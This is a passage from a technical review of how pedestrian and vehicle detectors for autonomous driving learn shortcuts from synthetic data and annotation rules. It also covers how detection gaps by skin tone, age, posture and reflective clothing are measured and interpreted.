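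It is unclear whether the improvement came from greater use of shape. DeepLabV3+'s shape bias, measured with Heinert and colleagues' formula, rose from 0.43 to 0.44 after the repainting. In the best version it fell to 0.39, because that network had also become better at using texture in infrared images. The repainted images were also grey, so they looked more like infrared images than the game's colour images did. That could explain part of the gain without any change in how the network used shape.

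None of these experiments removed texture, colour and shape separately from pedestrians and vehicles and then counted how many a driving detector missed. The detector tests by Michaelis and colleagues altered whole images, so they do not separate the effect of changing the road user's surface from that of changing the road's. The segmentation tests measure overlap between predicted and labelled regions, which can fall substantially even when every person is still detected.

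A direct test of reliance on texture would change only the pixels inside each annotated outline, for example by smoothing a person's clothing or giving a car a random surface, and compare miss rates before and after. Repeating the test at several distances would matter, because a pedestrian 50 pixels tall has little visible texture to remove. Results from classifiers cannot replace this test, because although many detectors start from a backbone trained on ImageNet and may rely on the same cues, later training on street images can change which cues they use.

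## Cues that exist only in the training data

Some spurious cues come from the way people made the dataset, whereas others, such as roads, shadows and snow, also exist outside it. Developers paste objects into photographs, render pedestrians with graphics software and draw boxes according to written rules. Each step can create a pattern that goes with the label throughout the training images but is absent on real roads.

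### Pasted edges

Pasting objects into pictures is an easy way to make training images, because the program that places each object can also record its class and bounding box. The cut outline around a pasted object may confuse a detector in tests that transplant objects, but in training the detector can learn to rely on it. If every labelled object has a cut outline and nothing else in the picture does, the outline predicts the label perfectly. A detector that learns to look for outlines will then miss real objects, which have none.

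Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, studied this with kitchen products instead of road users. They cut 11 products, such as a cereal box and a drink can, out of photographs and pasted them at random into pictures of indoor scenes. They trained Faster R-CNN on these composite images and tested it on real photographs of kitchens. The training sets in this table differ only in how the outlines of the pasted products were treated.

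| Treatment of the outline | AP on real photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which also changes the object's lighting | 58.4 |
| A mixture of treatments | 72.4 |
| A mixture, with each scene repeated under several treatments | 73.7 |

In the last version, the training set contains several copies of the same scene, with the same objects in the same places and only the outlines changed. The correct boxes are identical in all the copies, so relying on a particular kind of outline does not help the network predict them. Training on these copies raised AP by about 8 points over no blending.

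Poisson blending on its own performed worse than raw cut-and-paste, so a smoother outline is not enough. Variety seems to matter more. The gain was also uneven, with AP rising by 24 points for a tube of crisps but falling slightly for two other products.

Dwibedi and colleagues concluded that the detector had learned to ignore the outlines left by pasting. Their results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because blending also varies an object's colour and sharpness, and extra variety often helps anyway. Even with mixed blending, every labelled object still has a pasted outline of some kind. Pasting in unlabelled objects as well would break the link between outlines and labels. A detector trained with such distractors reached 76.2, but distractors also clutter the scenes, which may help for other reasons.

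### Rendered pedestrians in street images

Staging a scene in which a child runs in front of a moving car would be too dangerous, so developers render such scenes. *SynPeDS* (2022) is a fully synthetic dataset for analysing the safety of pedestrian detection in cities, made for the German research project KI Absicherung. A physically based renderer, which simulates how light behaves, produced the camera images. The software also supplies exact bounding boxes, pixel labels and descriptions of each pedestrian and the surroundings. The paper does not claim that the dataset is free of bias.

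The alternative is to add virtual people to real photographs. Savkin, Lapotre and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, did this for 2,975 Cityscapes images:

1. They used depth measurements from the stereo camera to find the ground and the free spaces on it.
2. They placed one to five 3D models of people in these spaces, so that nobody stood inside a wall or a parked car.
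3. They rendered the models with the settings of the real camera, which gives each person the right size and perspective.
4. They blended the rendered people into the photograph.

At this stage the lighting on the figures did not match the scene, and they were "clearly distinguishable by their synthetic optics". The team therefore trained a generator network to make the images look real, guided by a second network, the discriminator, that learned to tell the generator's output from real photographs. With an ordinary discriminator, the virtual pedestrians tended to disappear, because the discriminator detected them so easily that the generator did best by painting them out. This shows that a network can readily learn to pick out inserted figures, although it does not show that a pedestrian detector would.

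Savkin and colleagues solved the problem by applying one discriminator only to pedestrians and another only to the rest of the image. The resulting images had more natural lighting and softer edges. Training Mask R-CNN on them raised AP for people on real Cityscapes images from 33.0 to 35.6. For the segmentation network DeepLabv3, IoU for people hardly changed (77.1 to 77.3). The team did not report results for training on the unlit figures, so the lighting's contribution is unknown. The training images also contained real pedestrians, so learning what bodies look like would have helped in training even if the virtual pedestrians could be identified by their edges.

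### What can mark a rendered object

*Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (Hagn, 2024) examines rendering traces in SynPeDS and a second synthetic dataset, VALERIE, and explains that renderers often simulate an ideal pinhole camera. Real lenses blur the image and split colours slightly at edges, and real sensors add noise. Rendered edges are therefore unrealistically sharp. In a fully rendered image, every edge is too sharp, so sharpness alone does not reveal where the pedestrian is. In a photograph with virtual people added, only the people are too sharp and have too little noise, so the trace appears exactly where the pedestrian labels are. A separately rendered figure also casts no shadow on the photographed road unless the software adds one.

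Hagn added blur, colour fringes, noise and a realistic exposure to synthetic SynPeDS images, and adjusted the strength of each effect automatically. The procedure scored two segmentation networks on each Cityscapes image, one trained on the synthetic images and one on Cityscapes, and adjusted the effects to make the two sets of scores as similar as possible. Mean IoU on Cityscapes rose by about 7%. Because the settings were tuned on Cityscapes, the gain might be smaller on street images from another dataset.

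Rendered scenes also reuse the same few 3D models of people in different places, because high-quality models are expensive. A network can then learn those particular figures instead of people in general. In Hagn's experiments, IoU for people on Cityscapes rose with the number of different person models in the training data. A network trained on all of VALERIE, which has the most person models, came within 1% of the IoU of a network trained on Cityscapes itself.

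More images with the same pedestrian models did not have this effect. Networks trained on VALERIE used far fewer images than networks trained on SynPeDS but did better. This agrees with the compression account of learning, since a short rule is enough to memorise a hundred figures, however many images they appear in. But the datasets also differ in other ways, such as where people stand, so the number of pedestrian models is probably not the only cause.

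Using a generator to make renderings more realistic can introduce new artifacts. Hagn notes that generators trained on Cityscapes often add a Mercedes star at the bottom of the image, because the recording car's bonnet is visible in the real images.

### From renderings to real roads

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (Lim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a study of vehicles, shows how much appearance can matter when the scene stays the same. The researchers used a digital twin, a detailed 3D model of two real urban districts in South Korea. They found the route of each recorded drive in the twin, replaced every car, bus and truck with the most similar 3D model, and rendered an artificial copy of each recorded image. They then trained an image generator to turn the renderings into realistic pictures.

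The table shows AP on real images for FCOS3D, a monocular 3D detector, after training on different versions of the same drives.

| Training images | AP |
|---|---|
| Renderings | 6.86 |
| Renderings made realistic by the generator | 33.94 |
| Real photographs | 37.59 |
| Real photographs and realistic renderings | 38.60 |

The first two training sets have the same layout, with the same vehicles in the same positions. The 27-point difference must therefore come from appearance, not from unrealistic traffic or a different mix of vehicles. The remaining gap to real photographs is harder to interpret because the copies were not exact, and the boxes of real vehicles and their copies had an average IoU of only about 0.6.

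Lim and colleagues also tested in the opposite direction. Three detectors trained on real photographs kept between 47.5% and 57.6% of their AP when tested on the raw renderings. FCOS3D kept 47.5%, but when it was trained on renderings and tested on real images, it reached only 18% of the AP it achieved when trained on real photographs. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the two comparisons used different test images. The renderings therefore contain much of what a detector needs to recognise a vehicle, but training on them did not produce a detector that works on real images. The detector may have learned something that exists only in the renderings, or the rendered vehicles may have been too uniform.

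The main result is for a district for which developers have no labelled photographs. DETR3D, which combines several cameras, reached an AP of 45.50 after training only on realistic renderings, or 93% of the 48.83 it reached with real photographs of the district. With real photographs from other places, it reached 39.98. Another detector, PETR, did better with photographs from elsewhere (50.59) than with the renderings (49.07). Both detectors did best when trained on the renderings and the photographs from elsewhere together, with DETR3D reaching 51.02 and PETR 55.79.

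Lim and colleagues trained the detectors in these runs without real images of the district, but they trained the image generator on photographs from the same two districts. They also used the vehicle annotations from those photographs to build the matching renderings. The method therefore still needs recordings from the place where the car will drive. The study did not include pedestrians, who vary more in shape and posture than cars do.

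### Telling a shortcut from a domain gap

A domain gap is any loss of performance when images come from a different source than the training data. A detector trained on renderings may do badly on photographs because it relied on traces left by the renderer, or because it never saw rain, worn paint or people carrying umbrellas. Either problem lowers AP. A review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, lists spurious correlations as one possible cause of the gap, along with inaccurate models of the sensor or scene and a different mix of objects.

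The review reports that a small number of real images often improves a detector trained on synthetic ones by a surprising amount. One explanation it offers is that the real images correct a shortcut, since even one real pedestrian without a rendered edge breaks the rule that pedestrians have one. In Lim and colleagues' results, however, AP rose only from 33.94 to 34.30 when real photographs replaced 10% of the realistic renderings. The generator may already have removed most of the traces, but the team did not repeat the test with raw renderings, where a shortcut would be more likely.

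To test whether a detector uses a trace, researchers have to separate the trace from the object. They can remove the trace from the object and change nothing else, or add it to background that contains no object. The invented figures below show how often two detectors would report a person at a given place in a synthetic image.

| Place in the image | Detector that relies on bodies | Detector that relies on the trace |
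|---|---|---|
| Person with the trace | 90% | 90% |
| Person without the trace | 88% | 35% |
| Empty road with the trace | 2% | 60% |
| Empty road without the trace | 1% | 1% |

An ordinary synthetic test set contains only the cases in the first and last rows, where the detectors behave identically. Distinguishing them requires the cases in the two middle rows.

Each kind of trace needs a different edit. For a pasted outline, researchers could cut a person-shaped piece of road out of one image and paste it onto the road in another, using the same blending as for the pedestrians. For missing camera noise, they could add noise to the inserted person only, or smooth away the noise in a patch of empty road. For repeated 3D models, they could keep some models out of training and render them with the same software. If the detector finds the figures it was trained on but misses the new ones, it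 has memorised those figures rather than learned to detect traces of the rendering software.

These tests show that a detector relies on a trace, but not how much this reduces its detection accuracy on real roads. To measure that, researchers would have to train a second detector on data where the trace appears on unlabelled background patches as well as on pedestrians, and compare the miss rates of both detectors on real photographs. The first detector's training data should include the same number of background patches without the trace, since extra patches might help by themselves.

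In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind on detectors of faked faces. Many fakes consist of an artificial face blended into a real picture, so a detector could rely on signs of blending without learning anything about artificial faces. They blended each real face with a slightly altered copy of itself, which leaves the same signs but involves no artificial face. They added these images to the training data in two ways and tested the detectors on 15 datasets. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake above a random real face.

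| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 89.3% |
| Blended real faces added and labelled "fake" | 91.1% |
| Blended real faces added and labelled "real" | 82.8% |

Labelling blended faces as real made signs of blending a less reliable cue, and performance fell by 6.5 points. A detector that did not use those signs should have lost little performance.

In another experiment, Yermakov and colleagues brightened the face in real videos. When the brightened area had a hard edge, one leading detector needed only a 10% change to separate the edited faces from unedited ones almost perfectly. With a blurred edge, it needed a change of about 60% for similar results, so the edge was a much stronger cue than the odd lighting. Another detector, FS-VFM, was less sensitive.

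Blending is a sign of what the detector should find in face detection of this kind, but it has nothing to do with the target in pedestrian detection. No published driving study appears to have tested rendered or pasted pedestrians in this way, so it is unknown how much of the synthetic-to-real gap comes from shortcuts.

A synthetic image that looks real may still contain traces that people cannot see but a detector can use. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, point out that a detector can give different outputs for a real image and a synthetic one that look almost the same, because small changes in pixels can have a large effect on a neural network.

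### Boxes drawn by rule

Annotators' instructions can also create regularities in the labels. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) describes how the dataset of the same name was labelled. For each pedestrian, an annotator draws a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet. Software turns the line into a box whose width is always 0.41 times its height. A person 100 pixels tall gets a box 41 pixels wide, whether their arms are folded or stretched out. If a parked car hides the legs, the annotator estimates where the feet are, and the box covers the hidden part too.

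Drawing every pedestrian's box with the same shape keeps the body in the same position within each box, which makes training easier. Otherwise, a walking person's box would get wider and narrower with every step, and a box around only the visible part would shift when something hid one side. But the constant shape comes from the labeling rule, so a detector can predict only a height, as the simple detector built by Feifel and colleagues does, and never learn how wide people are.

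Other datasets use different rules. For *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), a set of street images from 12 European countries, annotators drew tight boxes around the outermost parts of the body, because pedestrians vary so much in shape. *WiderPerson* (2019) uses the ratio of 0.41 for ordinary pedestrians but allows boxes of any ratio for people who are partly hidden or in unusual poses.

These differences can turn a correct detection into an error. A person with outstretched arms might be 100 pixels tall and 90 pixels wide, which are also the dimensions of the tight box. A detector trained on CityPersons returns a box 41 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, centred on the body. The IoU is 41 / 90 = 0.46, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the benchmark counts a missed pedestrian and a false alarm. For a walker 60 pixels wide, the IoU is 0.68, which is a hit at 0.5 but a miss at 0.75.

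Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by training a detector on the same images with two sets of boxes, one drawn tightly around the visible parts and the other with a fixed shape. The log-average miss rate was 22.5% with the tight boxes and 15.1% with the fixed-shape boxes on CityPersons, and 37.5% and 26.9% on Caltech, an American dataset. They concluded that fixed-shape boxes make a detector generalise better. However, Caltech's boxes follow a similar rule, so the lower miss rate there could come from finding more people or from drawing the expected rectangle more often.

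A change in the test labels alone can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues scored one detector's output on the same Caltech images against the original annotations and a corrected set. The miss rate was 10.3% with the original annotations and 5.8% with the corrected ones. When they required an IoU of 0.75 instead of 0.5, the miss rate with the corrected annotations rose to 30.6%.

Simulated data have a similar problem, because a simulator's boxes may be looser or tighter than those drawn by people. In *Synth It Like KITTI*, Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on simulated lidar measurements and tested it on real ones. They shortened each vehicle's box by 0.2 m plus a quarter of the distance between the box and the outermost laser points. They found such adjustments crucial for precision on real data. Their detector did not use a camera, but the same mismatch could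 explain part of the synthetic-to-real gap for cameras, and better rendering would not remove that part.

### People who do not count

Annotation rules also determine who counts as a pedestrian. CityPersons separates people who walk, run or stand from riders, people who are sitting, and people in unusual postures such as stretching. The benchmark scores detectors only on the first group, which makes up 83% of the people in the dataset. Detecting someone from the other groups neither raises nor lowers a detector's score. Wheelchair users would presumably fall under "sitting", so a detector could miss all of them without affecting its score.

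Annotators also mark posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as ignore regions, which the benchmark excludes from scoring. This is reasonable, because a detector should not have to decide from a few pixels whether a figure in a shop window is real. But the benchmark therefore cannot show whether a detector mistakes people in advertisements for real pedestrians, an error that could make a vehicle brake.

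Caltech and CityPersons label pedestrians differently. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), Caltech's pedestrian labels include a sitting person and someone walking through an enclosed bridge above the street. A detector that learned from CityPersons to ignore such people would lose points on Caltech for missing them, even though ignoring them matches its training labels.

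Size limits have a larger effect. The standard CityPersons score only counts people at least 50 pixels tall, and EuroCity Persons puts people under 20 pixels into ignore regions. With the focal length of 720 pixels from the earlier examples, an adult 1.75 m tall shrinks to 50 pixels at 25 m, and a child 1.2 m tall at 17 m. A single limit in pixels therefore excludes children at distances where it still includes adults. A camera with a longer focal length increases both distances by the same factor.

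### Testing on another dataset

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one dataset and test it on another without further training, so any cue that exists only in the first dataset stops helping. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020), Hasan, Liao and colleagues ran such tests on pedestrian-specific detectors and general object detectors. The table shows log-average miss rates in per cent, so lower is better.

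| Detector | Caltech, trained on Caltech | Caltech, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet (pedestrians) | 6.1 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 47.3 |
| CSP (pedestrians) | 5.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 43.7 |
| BGCNet (pedestrians) | 4.1 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 41.4 |
| Faster R-CNN (general) | 9.7 | 11.8 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 36.5 |

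BGCNet was the best detector on both datasets when trained and tested on the same one, but Cascade R-CNN was the best when tested on a dataset it had not trained on. Both detectors use the same backbone, so the difference probably comes from the rest of their design. Hasan and colleagues blame design choices that developers had tailored to the benchmarks, such as fixed box shapes and candidate boxes matched to the usual sizes of pedestrians.

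They tested this with two versions of an older Faster R-CNN, one plain and one with the adjustments that Zhang and colleagues made for Caltech. After training on CityPersons, the adjusted version did better on CityPersons (15.4% against 24.1%) but worse on Caltech (21.1% against 17.6%). This is good evidence for their explanation, because the versions differ only in the adjustments. But when both were trained on Caltech, the adjusted version also did better on CityPersons (46.9% against 52.4%), so tailoring does not always harm transfer.

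A later and longer study, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), again found that general detectors usually transfer better than specialised ones. This advantage may not extend to every general design, as Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which the transformer DETR performed comparatively badly on unfamiliar images.

The training data mattered at least as much as the detectors' design. All the detectors did very badly on CityPersons after training on Caltech, which contains only 1,273 different people and averages fewer than one person per image. Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 3.4% on Caltech after training on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowd pictures from the web, compared with 6.2% after training on Caltech itself. But its miss rate for small pedestrians rose from 7.4% to 11.2%. On CityPersons, training on CrowdHuman gave a higher miss rate (15.1%) than training on CityPersons itself (11.2%).

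Some of the losses may be due to the rules for drawing boxes rather than missed people. CSP assumes boxes of a fixed shape, which EuroCity Persons does not use. When Hasan and colleagues trained and tested CSP on EuroCity Persons, its miss rate was 19.4%, compared with 6.9% for Cascade R-CNN. Poor generalisation to a new dataset cannot explain this gap. The mismatch in box shape is a likely cause, though the study did not check it.

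Differences in how datasets draw bounding boxes do not fully explain why detectors do worse on other datasets. KITTI also has tight boxes, yet Zhang and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN trained on CityPersons had a miss rate of 8.7% on KITTI, close to the 8.4% of one trained on KITTI itself. The model trained on KITTI had a miss rate of 51.2% on CityPersons. The boxes differ by the same amount in both directions, so most of this failure must have another cause, probably the small variety of people and places in KITTI, which was recorded in a single city.

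Lim and colleagues' vehicle results come from one dataset, where the annotation rules should be the same. DETR3D's AP was about 9 points lower after training on photographs from other places than after training on photographs from the test districts, even though the first set was about twice as large. A change of place alone can therefore lower AP substantially. The results do not show which features of the test districts' streets the detector had relied on when it was trained there.

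A cross-dataset test can detect that something in the training data fails to carry over, but its single score combines the effects of new streets, new people, a different camera and different labels. The effect of the labels is the easiest to separate. CityPersons outlines every person exactly, so researchers could count a pedestrian as found if the centre of a predicted box falls on that person's pixels, whatever the shape of the box. If a detector trained on another dataset has a high miss rate by IoU but a low one by this count, it is finding the people but drawing different boxes around them. If both rates are high, it is missing people, and tests that change one cue at a time can show why.

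## Missed pedestrians by skin tone, age, body size and clothing

Several teams have labelled the people in street images by skin tone, age or sex and compared how often detectors miss each group, because an overall miss rate does not show who is missed. A large gap between groups is a safety problem whatever its cause. The detector may be using a shortcut, such as relying on light skin because most people in its training images have it. The gap may also arise because one group appears smaller, darker or more often hidden in the images than another.

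### Skin tone and badly placed boxes

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) classified pedestrians in BDD100K by skin tone using the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types based on how easily skin burns in the sun. They called types 1 to 3 light and types 4 to 6 dark. Labels for small figures were inconsistent even when the same annotator repeated them, so the researchers kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. Three crowd workers judged each remaining person in the training images, and at least two agreed on light skin for 2,724 people and dark skin for 789. The researchers labelled the validation images themselves, identifying 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people.

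Eight versions of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, all trained on COCO, had an average AP of 92.0 for light-skinned people and 91.4 for dark-skinned people on the validation images at an IoU threshold of 0.5. At 0.75, the averages were 67.1 and 55.9. The detectors therefore seem to have found both groups about equally well but placed boxes less accurately around dark-skinned people, which can distort distance estimates.

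Occlusion does not explain the gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned people. When Wilson and colleagues excluded partly hidden people, AP at the 0.75 threshold rose to 74.6 for light-skinned people and 62.1 for dark-skinned people, and the gap grew slightly. Darkness does not seem to explain the gap either. By day, a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K scored 63.9 for light-skinned people and 58.4 for dark-skinned people. At night it scored 41.7 for light-skinned people and 53.2 for dark-skinned people, but the night images included only 15 dark-skinned people.

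Labelling rules may have contributed to the gap between groups. BDD100K's boxes often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while COCO's generally do not. If one group carried such things more often, a detector trained on COCO would lose more points on that group even if it detected people equally well in both. With the same backbone, Faster R-CNN had a gap of 9.5 points after training on COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K.

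Weighting examples of dark-skinned people three times as heavily in training reduced the AP gap between light- and dark-skinned people from 6.3 to 5.1 points and raised AP for both groups. Unequal emphasis in training may therefore explain some of the gap, but the change is small compared with the uncertainty in the data.

Wilson and colleagues warned about this uncertainty. They cautiously estimated that, with 100 people, the AP of the dark-skinned group is known only to within 17 points, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned people. They were somewhat more confident in the gap because it appeared in many models and in the larger training set. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them were tested on the same 100 people.

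### A skin-tone gap that disappeared

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) measured miss rates instead of AP. The team tested four general object detectors and four pedestrian-specific ones on 8,311 images from CityPersons, BDD100K, and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. Two annotators independently labelled each person as male or female and as a child or an adult, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion. For skin tone, the team reused Wilson and colleagues' labels for the BDD100K training images, so the two studies' samples of people are not independent.

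The table shows miss rates in per cent from the first version of the paper.

| Detector | Light skin | Dark skin | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.1 | 38.8 | 26.9 | 53.0 |
| RetinaNet | 10.8 | 38.8 | 20.9 | 48.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.4 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 30.8 |
| ALFNet | 42.6 | 44.0 | 36.6 | 53.5 |
| CSP | 61.4 | 64.8 | 37.7 | 50.4 |
| MGAN | 52.9 | 54.9 | 33.6 | 46.5 |
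| PRNet | 59.7 | 59.4 | 44.7 | 61.3 |

On average, the detectors' miss rate was 7.52 percentage points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people. Nearly all of this gap came from YOLOX and RetinaNet. Across the other six detectors, the average gap was 0.24 percentage points, and Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed dark-skinned people slightly less often than light-skinned people.

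In the 2024 revision, the average skin-tone gap was 0.44 points, with light-skinned people missed slightly more often. The gap between children and adults hardly changed, rising from 19.67 to 20.14 points. Several detectors had a different backbone in the revision. The four pedestrian-specific detectors had the same miss rates for children in both versions, while all four general detectors improved. The large skin-tone gaps for YOLOX and RetinaNet also disappeared. In dry weather, for example, YOLOX now missed 4.2% of light-skinned people and 3.5% of dark-skinned people.

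The new backbones may have removed the gap, but comparing the two versions cannot establish that. Either way, the 7.52-point figure applies only to two particular models, not to pedestrian detectors in general.

The number of people limits what even the revised figures can show. If a detector misses 30% of both groups, the 95% margin of error for the gap between them is:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/789 + 1/2,724)) = 0.036, or 3.6 points

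Averaging over eight detectors does not shrink the margin of error much, because they were all tested on the same people. A gap of 0.44 points is therefore compatible with no difference or with a difference of a few points in either direction. The original gaps of 28 points for RetinaNet and 31 for YOLOX were far too large to be due to chance. Li and colleagues described four of the gaps against dark-skinned people as statistically significant, but the miss rates in the table support only these two.

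### Light, fog and who else is in the picture

Dark-skinned people might be harder to detect at night, when they contrast less with the background. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues reported that the skin-tone gap grew from 7.14 points by day to 9.68 at night. This increase also came from YOLOX and RetinaNet. At night, the other six detectors missed light-skinned people about 2 points more often. Judging from the percentages, the night images contained only about 116 dark-skinned people.

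The revised version sorts images into three levels of contrast and finds the smallest average gaps at the highest level. But it measures contrast across the whole image, which does not show how visible each pedestrian was. Headlights and street lamps can give a night scene high contrast even if a pedestrian in dark clothes barely stands out from the road.

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, tested the transformer DETR on FACET, a set of photographs labelled on a ten-point skin-tone scale. They simulated darkness by dimming every pixel. Recall fell for all skin tones, and at every level of darkness it was highest for the lightest skin and lowest for the darkest. When they used FACET's own lighting labels instead, light-skinned people had an advantage in well-lit photographs but not in dim ones, the opposite of what the contrast explanation predicts.

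The team then removed every photograph that contained people of more than one skin tone. In the remaining photographs, DETR had higher recall for dark-skinned than for light-skinned people. Pathiraja and colleagues suggest that the mix of people in a picture affects the detector. The filter may also have left different kinds of photographs for each skin tone, such as portraits for one and crowds for another. Because the ranking reversed when the photographs changed, these results are poor evidence that skin tone itself caused the original gap.

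The CARLA simulator gave researchers more control because they could repeat a drive with a different pedestrian model. Skin tone made little difference to detection when two figures wore similar clothes. However, the simulator had only one suitable figure for each tone, and only their faces and hands showed skin. Small bodies, which represented children, were harder to detect. The largest difference in average recall between body sizes was 9.45 points in clear air and 4.95 points in the thickest fog. The smaller gap in fog is hardly an improvement, because detection became worse for everyone.

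### Why detectors miss more children

The evidence about children is much stronger. In the first version of Li and colleagues' study, all eight detectors missed more children than adults on all four datasets, and 30 of the 32 differences were statistically significant. The gap was about 20 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points even though the sample contained only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults.

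The imbalance between adults and children in the test images did not create the gap. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with random samples of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults, and the results barely changed. They varied only the test data, so this check did not measure whether detectors would do better if trained on more images of children.

Height in pixels probably accounts for part of the gap. Li and colleagues found that both children and undetected pedestrians tended to have small boxes, but they did not compare children and adults of the same height in the image. An invented example shows how height alone can create a gap. Suppose a detector's miss rate depends only on height:

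| Height in the image | Miss rate for everyone | Share of adults | Share of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 pixels | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Over 100 pixels | 10% | 60% | 20% |

Adults: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%

Children: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%

The detector's miss rate is 12 percentage points higher for children than for adults, even though it is equally likely to miss a child and an adult of the same height. Comparing children with adults in the same height row would make the gap disappear. If a gap remained after matching by height, something other than height would have to cause it, such as body proportions, posture, clothing or where children stand.

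Matching on height tests whether a detector treats children and adults of the same image size differently, but it can understate the danger to children. With the camera from the earlier examples, a child 17 m away is as tall in the image as an adult 25 m away, so matching compares a nearby child with a more distant adult. For safety, the relevant comparison is between children and adults at the same distance, where the child is smaller in the image. A detector with no gap after matching could therefore still detect children later than adults.

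Pathiraja and colleagues' simulation supports the idea that body size matters mainly at a distance. DETR's confidence scores were lower for small bodies than for large ones far from the car, but not close to it. However, this comparison used only correct detections, so it leaves out pedestrians the detector missed.

None of these comparisons include wheelchair users, and the usual CityPersons score probably excludes them too. Li and colleagues did not label disability because they considered it too hard to identify consistently in images from a car.

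### Posture and the shape of the box

A much larger study shows that gaps can persist among people who appear large in the image. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compared the miss rates of eight detectors at several confidence thresholds, using 194,909 pedestrians from European street images. Annotators had marked each pedestrian's joints and body orientation.

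At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or bent, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for people with a bent elbow. People seen from the side, as someone crossing the road usually is, had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than people facing away.

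The team repeated the tests on people taller than 110 pixels. Every gap kept its direction, and on average none changed by more than about 1.4 points. Small size is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of posture, although heights still varied above the cut-off. The study did not compare children with adults.

How benchmarks count hits may explain part of the gap for people seen from the side. Detectors trained on CityPersons learn its fixed box shape, but this test used tight boxes. A person standing side-on might be 100 pixels tall and 20 wide. If the detector returns the fixed-shape box, which is 41 pixels wide, its IoU with the tight box is 20 / 41 = 0.49, and the benchmark counts a miss.

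One comparison by Khoshkdahan and colleagues fits this explanation. YOLOv12-S, trained only on COCO, missed people seen from the side 3.7 points more often than people seen from behind. After further training on CityPersons, the gap grew to 7.9 points. The box shape cannot explain everything, because the same training reduced the gap between people with their legs together and people with their legs apart.

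Hiding parts of the body had a larger effect than posture. Miss rates were on average 21.1 points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12.2 points higher for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 points higher for an eye, ear or the nose. A parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide most of a child, so occlusion could also contribute to the gap between children and adults in ordinary traffic. Occlusion is less likely to explain Li and colleagues' result, because they left out people who were substantially hidden.

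### Reflective clothing and production cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US crash-testing organisation, tested the automatic emergency braking of three 2023 cars by changing a dummy's clothes between runs and keeping everything else the same. Researchers cannot change a real pedestrian's age or skin tone in this way. The results appear in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) and in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025) by Kidd and Spivey, who ran the test.

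Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a crosswalk at night while an adult-sized dummy crossed from the near or far side. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, black clothing with a reflective jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The strips help human drivers recognise a person's movement. The crosswalk was either unlit or lit to 10 lux or 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends. The researchers ran each combination up to three times, for 167 runs in total.

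The table shows how much two of the cars slowed on average before reaching the dummy, with low-beam headlights.

| Car and lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
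| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in all but one of its 53 runs. In that run, with reflective strips and 10 lux of light, it still slowed by more than 80%.

At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% on average for a dummy in black, but did not slow at all when the same clothes had reflective strips added. Low light cannot explain the difference, because the light was the same in both cases and the strips reflected more of it. The Honda's results without street lighting are less informative, because it did not slow for any clothing and so the strips could not make it worse.

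The test measured braking, so it does not show which part of the system failed. A car can fail to brake even after its detector has found a person. All three cars used cameras, and two also had radar. Kidd and Spivey do not know the cause, but they suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as separate segments instead of a complete human form. Glare in the camera is another possibility.

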